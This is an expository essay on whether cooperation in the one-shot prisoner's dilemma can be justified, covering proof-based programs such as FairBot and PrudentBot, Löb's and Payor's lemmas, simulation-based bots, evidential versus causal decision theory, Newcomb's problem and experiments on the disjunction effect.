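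Duclaux and colleagues use this to settle how two programs play against each other, a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell left open in 2022. The first program, a relative of FairBot with a limit on proof length, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The second cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The two programs must make opposite moves, and the first never cooperates with a defector, because its proof system is sound. So the first defects and the second cooperates, whatever the length limit. The result is a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

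The theorem doesn't cover maximisers, because the payoff table changes when you swap C and D. But it is a counterexample to the idea that players who reason in the same system, with the same resources, must make the same move. The second program gets 0 although its reasoning contains no mistake. Its opponent defects, but no proof of this is short enough for the program to find.

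## Can programs cooperate by proof without assuming sameness?

A program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates doesn't need to check whether they are alike, and their code may have nothing in common. If two such programs cooperate, their matching moves are a result of the reasoning rather than a premise. Hofstadter would prefer this to cooperation that depends on the programs being copies.

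### Submitting programs instead of moves

Suppose Ann and Bob each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. A referee runs each program on the other's source code, and the outputs are the moves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs where neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs.

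The simplest program that can sustain cooperation compares its opponent's code with its own, character by character. It cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot and trace it to J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee in the 1980s, and then to Tennenholtz. (A program can refer to its own full text by a trick called quining, in which it stores a text with a gap and fills the gap with a copy of that text.)

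If Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If Bob switches to anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1, so he has no reason to switch. Dominance doesn't rule out mutual cooperation here, because Ann's move depends on which program Bob submits. But two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium. Suitable programs can sustain any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each gets at least 1.

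A trivial difference in text can easily stop two CliqueBots from cooperating. If Bob copies Ann's CliqueBot and changes one word in a comment (a note for human readers that the computer skips), the two programs still follow the same steps, but their texts differ, so both defect. Critch (2016) calls this kind of test for equality "a fragile condition". Ann could give her program a list of other texts to cooperate with, but she would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

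### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues propose an alternative, FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. We assume for now that FairBot can search all proofs, however long, although no real computer could do this.

Two FairBots look as if they should wait for each other forever. To show that they don't, let *A* be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first":

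1. PA proves □*B* → *A*, because that is how the first program works.
2. PA proves □*A* → *B*, because that is how the second program works.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each half, so PA proves □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
4. So PA proves □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *A* and *B*.
6. So both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Slepnev was the first to prove this. When the two programs are exact copies, *A* and *B* are equivalent and the proof is shorter, but Barasz and colleagues give the longer version because it doesn't require the programs to be copies. The programs may be written in different programming languages, and may even use formal systems that contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, cooperates with one that searches in PA′, which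 adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The proof still works because it only requires both systems to contain PA.

FairBot also cooperates with Slepnev's matcher, which looks instead for a proof that both players make the same move. If PA proved that both cooperate, FairBot would have its proof that the matcher cooperates, and the matcher would have its proof that the moves match, so both would cooperate. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate.

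FairBot belongs to a family of programs that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent acts only on what is provable about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler programs. If PA proves that two opponents always behave alike, a modal agent treats them alike, so changing a comment in an opponent's source code makes no difference to it.

### Why the same circle doesn't end in defection

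It is tempting to run the proof again with "defects" in place of "cooperates":

1. Suppose PA proves that both FairBots defect.
2. A FairBot defects if PA has no proof that its opponent cooperates.
3. If PA is consistent, it has no such proof, given line 1. So both FairBots defect.

The argument fails at line 3. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it proves only "if PA is consistent and proves that both defect, then both defect". Löb's theorem requires the implication without the consistency condition. PA+1 does prove that implication, but this doesn't help, because Löb's theorem for PA+1 applies to proofs in PA+1, and the proofs here are in PA.

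The difference between the two moves therefore comes from FairBot's code. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects if it finds none, and PA can prove that a search succeeds but not that an unlimited search fails. Swapping the two moves in the code changes the result. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies versions with a limit *k* on the length of proofs. DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") is FairBot with this limit, and CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") is DUPOC with the moves swapped. For large *k*, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect.

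Two DUPOCs cooperate, while two CUPODs get only 1 each. Most people expect the reverse, since CUPOD seems more cooperative and never defects against a cooperator. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does against itself, and after five minutes of discussion around 95% guessed that it defects. The usual reason was that DUPOC would have to prove that DUPOC proves that DUPOC proves, and so on, until it reached its limit on proof length.

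### What FairBot needs from PA

Let DefectBot be the program that always defects. Whether FairBot is safe against it comes down to the consistency of PA:

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects.
2. So PA also proves that DefectBot cooperates only if PA is inconsistent.
3. So FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA is inconsistent.

This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to "PA is consistent". PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot either. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves both.

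Against some other opponents, consistency isn't enough to protect FairBot. For example, the FairBot that searches PA′, which is consistent but unsound, might face a program that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA′ proves that this program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the program actually defects and FairBot gets 0. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. They show that FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound. According to Levine, it is enough that PA proves only true things about what the programs do.

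### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 by cooperating with a program that always cooperates, though it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, and quote Binmore's view that rational players should be able to "exploit bad play by the opponents". For anyone who finds this harsh, they give the example of a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus formally counts as a cooperator, because it could mutate into something nastier but almost certainly won't, yet nobody thinks she is obliged to cooperate in return by infecting her friends.

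PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

A program that always cooperates fails the second test. Here is what FairBot and PrudentBot earn, with their own payoff first:

| | Always cooperates | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
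| **PrudentBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The proof that two PrudentBots cooperate goes like this:

1. PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates.
2. PA+1 proves that PA has no such proof. So PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.
3. So each PrudentBot passes the other's second test. PA can verify this, because it only has to check a finished proof.
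4. The first test is the only one left, and it is the same as FairBot's. The argument from Löb's theorem works as before.

FairBot passes the second test too, because PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot. So PrudentBot and FairBot also cooperate.

If both tests used PA, PrudentBot would need a proof in PA that it defects against DefectBot to pass the second test. That claim is again equivalent to the consistency of PA, so no such proof exists, and two of these PrudentBots would defect against each other. If both tests used PA+1, passing the second would require a proof in PA+1 that PA+1 is consistent, and the bots would fail in the same way. The second test therefore has to use a stronger system than the first. It could also use PA+2 or anything higher, which would let PrudentBot recognise more potential cooperators.

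Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must consider how its opponent treats a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot but defect against a program that always cooperates. If PA proves that some program X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves the same of a program that always cooperates, so if X considers only how its opponent treats X, it has to treat both the same way.

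No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because for any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

### When the search has to end

Critch's version of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit also covers a finite FairBot. Let *p*[*k*] be a sentence that mentions a number *k*, and let □<sub>*k*</sub> mean "has a proof of at most *k* characters". Suppose the proof system proves that, for all large enough *k*,

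$$\Box_k\, p[k] \rightarrow p[k].$$

Then for all large enough *k*, *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters. If *p*[*k*] is "DUPOC with limit *k* cooperates with its copy", the implication follows from the program's code, so two DUPOCs cooperate when *k* is large enough. For small *k*, the programs can play badly. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD can't prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects.

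The theorem also requires that the system can verify its own proofs with a reasonable amount of work. Critch and colleagues assume that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, in which the work grows at most as the sixteenth power of the length. This is still enough, because the argument only applies the bound to proofs much shorter than *k*.

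The length limit changes the difficulty about consistency without removing it. The system can always prove that a *finite* search fails, by going through every candidate, but the proof may be too long to be useful. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches up to *k* characters for a proof that it defects against itself. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects:

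1. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system is sound, the program finds none.
2. So the program defects.
3. So "this program defects against itself" is true but has no proof of *k* characters or fewer.

In general, we can't count on a proof of at most *k* characters that a search up to *k* characters has failed. A PrudentBot with a length limit needs such a proof to show that it defects against DefectBot. If both its tests have the limit *k*, it cooperates with its copy only if the system can prove, in about *k* characters, that no proof of up to about *k* characters ends in a contradiction. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist, and without them two of these PrudentBots defect. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for finite programs "with the right parameters". One obvious parameter to change is the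 limit on the second test, since a larger limit does what PA+1 does for unlimited searches.

The programs can also cooperate probabilistically. Critch and colleagues describe a DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. When two of these programs play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*<sup>2</sup> if their sources of randomness are independent. For *q* = 0.9, these values are 80% and 81%.

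### Payor's lemma

A lemma by James Payor gives a shorter route to cooperation. It states that if PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA proves *x*. *x* can be any sentence, but here it is "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads □*x* → *x* as "the group is trustworthy": if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. The assumption of the lemma is then that everyone cooperates if the group is provably trustworthy. The proof takes six lines:

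1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), because if *x* is true, anything implies it.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), from line 1.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because PA has just proved line 4.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

We could finish the proof at line 4 by applying Löb's theorem. Instead, the proof uses the lemma's assumption a second time, so it needs only the first two of the three conditions on □, and not the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* says this takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with 18 using Löb's theorem if we include that theorem's proof.

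The post applies the lemma to a group of three programs, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. Together, their code gives line 3, so all three cooperate. Each program could instead look for a direct proof that everyone cooperates. That works too, but according to the post the proof is longer and more nested, with each program reasoning about what the others prove about the others.

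The trustworthiness test uses the material conditional □*x* → *x*, which could have made it unsafe. If PA proved that *x* has no proof, it would also prove the conditional vacuously, and the programs would cooperate for that reason alone. But if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable. Löb's theorem also shows that if PA proves □*x* → *x*, it proves *x*. So when one of these programs cooperates, PA proves that everyone does, and if PA is sound, nobody exploits that program.

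### Programs that test a conditional

Hofstadter's player thinks "if I cooperate, the others will too". Critch and colleagues have a program that comes close to this, CIMCIC ("Cooperate if My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"), which cooperates if it finds a proof of

$$\text{I cooperate} \rightarrow \text{my opponent cooperates}.$$

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other if their proof-search limits are large enough, even though they might seem stuck, each waiting for the other to go first. If there were a short proof that both cooperate, a few more lines would prove the conditional each program searches for, that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. Both would then cooperate, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it follows that they do. CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate for the same reason. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it has proved the conditional, which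 means its opponent cooperates too.

The arrow is again the material conditional, and a conditional that was true only because CIMCIC doesn't cooperate would undermine the analysis. CIMCIC's code protects against this. A proof that CIMCIC doesn't cooperate would make the conditional provable, so CIMCIC would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved a falsehood. Nesov's repair clause gave the maximiser much the same protection.

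A program called DIMCID has no such luck. It looks for a proof of

$$\text{I cooperate} \rightarrow \text{my opponent defects}$$

and defects if it finds one. Critch and colleagues meant it to pre-empt exploitation, and gave it as an easy exercise that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is wrong:

1. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects.
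2. Then "DIMCID cooperates" is provably false, so the conditional above is provable for an empty reason.
3. So DIMCID finds a proof of it and defects.
4. So if it is provable that DIMCID defects, it defects. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and DIMCID defects.

This argument doesn't depend on who the opponent is, so DIMCID defects against everybody once its limit is large enough. In practice it behaves like DefectBot, though its programmer may have wanted it to defect only in self-defence.

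The same work shows that DUPOC and DIMCID defect against each other, a case Critch and colleagues had left open. Another case they left open, CUPOD against CIMCIC, is still unresolved. Three outcomes are possible, because CUPOD never defects against a cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues show that the outcome depends on whether two particular proofs fit within the length limit. Finding either proof would also give the proof system a short proof of its own consistency up to about that length.

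### Running the opponent instead

Binmore's machines never finished because each simulated the other. Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to avoid this in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each simulation may start another, but every program in the chain has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately and ending the chain, so the chain is ten programs long on average. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the first.

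Neither author gains by switching. If Bob submits a program that defects with probability *p*, Ann's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *p*), and he gets on average

$$3 - (1 - 3\varepsilon)\,p - (1 - \varepsilon)\,p^2.$$

If ε is at most 1/3, this is never more than the 3 he gets by cooperating. With ε = 0.1, he gets 1.4 by always defecting.

This kind of program needs no formal system, so it doesn't depend on one being consistent, but DefectBot exploits it a tenth of the time. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer worked out in 2025 which equilibria programs of this kind can reach. Levine reports that people who favour simulation find it more robust than proof search, and "less mind-bending".

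Oesterheld also argued that simulation takes less computation than searching for proofs, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs can test promising proofs first. If two DUPOCs start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. But that proof depends on the details of both programs, so somebody has to find it beforehand or write a program that searches cleverly.

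### How much of this is superrationality?

Barasz and colleagues think that their results support some of the intuitions behind superrationality. FairBot avoids several of Hofstadter's difficulties. Nobody has to assume that the players are alike, and the proof works for programs in different languages with different axioms. It also makes sense of his "benign circle of logic", because Löb's theorem shows that a self-fulfilling prediction can be provable without outside support. But the same circular reasoning is equally sound for two CUPODs, which prove that they will both defect and then do so.

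What breaks the tie is the programmer's choice of default. FairBot's code doesn't mention the payoffs, so FairBot can't be cooperating because 3 is more than 1. Its author may choose it for that reason. If Ann and Bob could submit only FairBot or DefectBot, they would face this table:

| | Bob submits FairBot | Bob submits DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann submits FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann submits DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

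Ann can't lose by submitting FairBot, and she may gain 2. A firm believer in dominance would submit it too, because Bob's program reads Ann's and responds to it. But Hofstadter insisted that a player's choice has no effect on the others, and he meant his argument to work without any such effect.

Duclaux and colleagues show precisely why it matters that programs can read each other. Suppose each player could always replace her program with one that makes any move she likes and looks the same to her opponent. They prove that the pure program equilibria then produce exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Hofstadter's twenty friends were in this position, because each phoned in a single letter and no one could inspect the reasoning behind it.

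Programs may be able to cooperate without complete information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues also ran the game with eight programs that receive only partial information about which program they face, using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80% and the information was about the opponent's behavior, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 47%, every equilibrium was mutual defection. Programs that required certainty needed complete information for full cooperation to be an equilibrium.

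FairBot also doesn't settle the last step of the original argument. It cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates. A player with that proof who cared only about her own payoff would defect and take the 5. FairBot doesn't, because its code doesn't let it reconsider, and if it did, the proof that both cooperate would no longer work. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational players will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They note that the results require a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and enormous computations, and doubt that they apply directly to people, who can read each other's minds only a little.

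## Is it enough to predict that the other will probably choose as you do?

People can't read each other's source code, but Ann may still think that Bob is a lot like her. She can then take her own cooperation as a sign that he is probably cooperating too. Kollin gave similar advice to agents whose algorithms are only roughly alike. This claim is much weaker than the sameness premise, because Ann only needs a high enough probability that Bob will choose as she does, not proof that he will or a belief that reason compels him to.

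### How high the probability has to be

Let *p* be Ann's matching probability, and suppose for now that it is the same whichever move she makes. If she cooperates, she gets 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. If she defects, she gets 1 with probability *p* and 5 otherwise. Her expected payoffs (averages weighted by probability) are therefore

$$\text{C: } 3p, \qquad \text{D: } p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p.$$

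Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 80%, Ann expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. At 60%, she expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting.

For any prisoner's dilemma with temptation *T*, reward *R*, punishment *P* and sucker's payoff *S*, the condition is

$$p > \frac{T-S}{(T-S)+(R-P)}.$$

*T* − *S* is always larger than *R* − *P*, so the threshold is always above one half. The threshold is the same in Hofstadter's twenty-player game, because each player's winnings were the sum of nineteen two-player games.

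It matters that *p* is the same after either move. Suppose Ann thinks that nine people in ten defect, whatever she does. If she defects, she has a 90% chance of matching Bob, but if she cooperates, she has only a 10% chance. She expects 0.3 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. In general, if *c* is the probability of a match when she cooperates and *d* the probability when she defects, cooperating comes out ahead only if

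$$3c + 4d > 5.$$

Hofstadter's friends fell well short of this. Each cooperator matched 5 of the other 19 players and each defector matched 13, so 3*c* + 4*d* was about 3.5. Ann has to learn something new about Bob's move from her own, so forecasting how a group will split isn't enough.

This calculation doesn't need a theory of play. Ann can get her estimate from experience with people like Bob, and he may arrive at his move by proof, habit or mistake. Her probabilities have to fit together, but she doesn't have to prove that her reasoning is consistent. The calculation doesn't need decisiveness either, since occasional disagreement among rational people could be why *p* is 75%. The 80% agreement in Titelbaum and Kopec's room of ten reasoners would be high enough here if it held whichever move Ann made.

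Ann needs a rule that lets her count what her move indicates about Bob as a reason to make it. Philosophers have disagreed about that rule for about half a century.

### Evidence and influence

Evidential decision theory accepts the rule. It tells Ann to judge each move by the payoff she would expect if she learned that she had made it, which is what the calculation with *p* does. Causal decision theory rejects it, and tells her to judge each move by what it would bring about. Since she can't influence Bob, she has to use the same probability *q* that he cooperates when she works out both payoffs:

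$$\text{C: } 3q, \qquad \text{D: } 5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q.$$

Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, whatever *q* is. The matching probability *p* doesn't appear in this expression, so it doesn't affect the advantage of defecting, even if *p* is 1.

Critics usually complain that evidential decision theory confuses getting good news with causing a good outcome. People in a doctor's waiting room are more likely to be ill than people who stayed at home. If Ann wakes up with a pain in her side, learning that she will stay at home would be good news, but staying at home won't make her any healthier.

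Causal decision theorists have their own awkward case, Newcomb's problem. Ann sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right thousands of times has already decided what to put in the opaque box, and put the million there only if she predicted that Ann would take that box alone. Whatever the opaque box contains, Ann gets $1,000 more by taking both. But people who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1 million, while people who take both nearly always get $1,000.

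*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* remarks that someone who takes both boxes and thinks this rational may still feel uneasy watching people who take only one get rich, and may wish to have been one of them. This wish is consistent with thinking it rational to take both boxes. It can pay to be the sort of person for whom predictors leave $1 million, even if taking the extra $1,000 is the better choice once the boxes are full.

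### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs of a "symmetricized" Newcomb problem. He then argued that there is a way out of the dilemma if both players' choices are predictable and one player leads while the other follows.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are the same. In his example, two prisoners are each offered $1,000, and each also gets $1 million if the *other* turns the $1,000 down. The possible payoffs are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, so this is a prisoner's dilemma where taking the $1,000 is defecting.

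To turn Newcomb's problem into this game, Lewis removes whatever isn't essential to it:

1. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process that *could* have served as the basis for one.
3. One such process is to put a replica of you in the same situation and see what it does.
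4. The easiest replica to find is another person in your position, such as your fellow prisoner.

With these payoffs, Bob doesn't have to be a good replica of Ann, because the formula above gives a threshold of only 1,001,000/2,000,000, or 50.05%. Lewis gets the same figure for the average of the two matching probabilities, *c* and *d*. He can use the average because taking the $1,000 gains a prisoner exactly $1,000 whatever the other does. With Hofstadter's payoffs, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the average alone doesn't determine whether to cooperate.

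Lewis also points out that the prisoners could be alike because they share the same kinds of irrationality. This is an advantage of the evidential argument over Hofstadter's, which works only for players who reason well.

He would take the $1,000 no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were of deciding alike. He grants that those who turn it down are justified in expecting their partners to do the same. But Ann's choice doesn't affect whether she gets her million, so he thinks she may as well take the $1,000. Both sides can therefore agree on every probability in the story and still disagree about what she should do.

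Leslie (1991) thinks some of Lewis's own points count against Lewis's position. He imagines that you have an exact double in the other half of the universe. If you throw a stone, your double must throw one too, or he wouldn't be your double. So if you want a bird killed over there, you need only throw a stone in the right way here. Leslie admits that this "quasi-causing", as he calls it, isn't true causation, but he considers it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

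A causal decision theorist will answer that the double throws his stone because of what happens in his half of the universe. Whether he *would* have kept still if you had depends on whether we hold fixed his likeness to you or his throw, the same choice that came up with counterfactual beliefs. Leslie's argument also needs an exact double. If Bob matches Ann only 75% of the time, her cooperating doesn't guarantee that he will, and she has to rely on the evidential rule instead.

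Christoph Schmidt-Petri tries to make both puzzles less mysterious. He argues that if players aim to maximise their payoffs, the symmetry of the prisoner's dilemma implies that they will behave alike, so a prediction that they will match is unsurprising. That may explain why Ann expects a match, but mutual defection is also a match, so she can't work out from symmetry which rule to use.

### What Ann already knows about herself

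Evidential decision theorists reply to the case of the doctor that Ann already knows about the pain in her side. Among people with that pain, those who see a doctor are no more likely to be ill than those who don't, so her decision to go is no further evidence that she is ill. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the idea that you can feel the inclination behind your choice. It gives the theory a more sensible answer about doctors, but it may also remove the theory's reason to cooperate.

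Suppose that Ann and Bob come from the same town. In half of all towns people are trusting and cooperate 90% of the time, and in the other half they are wary and cooperate 10% of the time. Within a town, people decide independently. If Ann doesn't know which kind of town she comes from, her cooperating would be good evidence that it is a trusting one. Her matching probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so the evidential rule favours cooperating. But if she looks inward and notices how trusting she is, the picture changes:

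| | Expected from C | Expected from D |
|---|---|---|
| Ann doesn't know her inclination | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| Ann knows that she is trusting | 2.70 | 4.60 |
| Ann knows that she is wary | 0.30 | 1.40 |

Once she knows her inclination, she knows what kind of town Bob comes from, and she learns nothing more about him from her move. Under both theories, she should then defect.

One reply is that people often don't know their inclinations until they act on them. Sidney Nagel, for example, lost a night's sleep before he phoned Hofstadter, and he presumably had no clear idea that night which way he leaned.

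A better reply is that the table's figures hold only if people in the same town decide independently. If Ann and Bob share a way of thinking, and not only a general tendency, whatever leads her to go against her town's habit will probably lead him to do the same. If they always deviate together, she matches him 100% of the time, even after she knows that she is trusting. Exact copies are the extreme case, since they share every step from the first inclination to the final move. The objection is therefore strong for players who merely have similar backgrounds, but very weak for near copies.

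In both the objection and the replies, Ann predicts her own move while she is still deciding. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a principle against circularity in choices, which he compares to principles that Bertrand Russell and others adopted because of the logical paradoxes. It implies limits on predicting your own choices like those that Levi and Spohn had proposed. Gaifman also discusses how such circularity bears on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. If Ann can't assign a probability to her own cooperation, she can't calculate *p* in the textbook way, by dividing the probability that both cooperate by the probability that she does. She would have to estimate it directly, for example from how often similar pairs have made the same choice.

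### Cooperation that disappears when the other's move is known

Psychologists have looked for signs that people reason this way. If Ann knows Bob's move, her own can't be evidence about it. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, she should then defect, so people who cooperate only because their choice is evidence about the other player's should stop once they know what the other player did.

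In Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), subjects played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, sometimes after learning what the other player had chosen. *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) reports that 3% of these subjects cooperated when they knew the other had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

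This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, under which you should defect without knowing the other's move if you would defect either way. It also rules out some simpler explanations. If people cooperated only out of kindness towards cooperators, the cooperation rate when the other's move is unknown should be between 3% and 16%.

Shafir and Tversky attributed the extra cooperation to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could affect the other player's without really believing that it does. They also gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem in which a computer program made the prediction from a database of earlier choices, and 65% took only the opaque box. An evidential decision theorist would say that neither result need involve magical thinking.

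Later experiments found the same pattern, but sometimes only faintly. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked players what they believed the other would do instead of telling them. Li and Taplin published another replication in 2002. Busemeyer and colleagues compare these with the original and with an experiment of their own. These are the rates of cooperation:

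| | Other defects | Other cooperates | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Croson | 33% | 68% | 70% |
| Li and Taplin | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |

Busemeyer and colleagues consider the two earlier replications less convincing than the original, which seems right given their gaps of 2 and 6 points. Croson also found the effect in an asymmetric version of the game and in a game that isn't a dilemma, so the effect doesn't seem to require players to be in identical positions.

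The 2006 experiment found the larger gap, but its design leaves room for doubt. Eighty-eight students each played 18 prisoner's dilemmas, seeing each of six payoff tables three times. They knew they were playing against computer programs, which fits poorly with the view that people cooperate because the other player is like them, though Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that people may feel the same way about computers. The students also always saw each table first without being told the other player's move, so some of the drop in cooperation could come from practice.

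Confusion could also explain these numbers. If some people guess at random when they don't know the other's move, cooperation rises towards 50%, and all the rates for unknown moves except Croson's lie between the rates for known moves and 50%. Busemeyer and colleagues reject this explanation because of a related experiment by Tversky and Shafir. Subjects could repeat a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Of those who knew they had won the first round, 69% played again, as did 59% of those who knew they had lost. When they didn't know, only 36% did, and random guessing alone wouldn't bring the rate below 50%.

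But FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Ziano and colleagues failed to reproduce that result in 2021. They did reproduce a second result from the same paper. In that study, as Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) describe it, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told they had passed, 54% bought it, as did 57% of those told they had failed. Only 32% of those who didn't yet know bought it, and 61% preferred to pay $5 to put off the decision until they had their result.

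Shafir and colleagues suggest that people want a definite reason for what they do. A student who has passed can treat the holiday as a reward, and one who has failed can treat it as a consolation, but a student still waiting for the result has neither reason. This explanation doesn't involve predicting what a similar player will do. Something similar could be happening in the prisoner's dilemma, where you defect against a defector to protect yourself and against a cooperator to make an extra profit.

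Busemeyer and colleagues explain the effect with a mathematical model borrowed from quantum theory, in which a person's intentions and her beliefs about the other player can interfere like waves. The model comes within three percentage points of each of their three results, but it uses four adjustable numbers to fit them. They acknowledge that they don't have enough data for a rigorous test.

The experiments show that some people cooperate only while the other player's move is unknown, but they are much weaker evidence about why. Economists can at least distinguish magical thinking from kindness in theory. Daley and Sadowski (2016), in their supplement to *Magical Thinking*, prove that their model of it differs in prisoner's dilemmas from standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity.

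### Seeing only how similar you are

If similarity matters, it would help to measure it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study players who each submit a policy, as in the games between programs, but here the policies can't read each other. Each policy receives only one number, which indicates how different the two are.

In the simplest example, Ann and Bob each choose a threshold, and each player's policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that player's threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is drawn separately for each player and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If Ann picks 1/2 and Bob picks 3/4, the distance is 1/4, so Ann's policy cooperates a quarter of the time and Bob's cooperates half the time.

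If Ann and Bob both pick a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and they always cooperate. If Ann lowers her threshold by a small amount *x*, she defects with probability 2*x*, because her threshold has fallen by *x* and the number she sees has risen by *x*. Bob, whose threshold hasn't changed, defects with probability *x*. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Ann gains 1 whenever she defects and loses 3 whenever Bob does. On average she gains 2*x* and loses 3*x*, so lowering her threshold leaves her worse off, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

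With Hofstadter's temptation of 5, the same scheme doesn't quite work. Defecting against a cooperator now gains 2, so for small *x* Ann gains about 4*x* and still loses only about 3*x*. The highest threshold the players can share in equilibrium is 2/3. Each player then cooperates two-thirds of the time and averages about 2.56, which is far better than 1.

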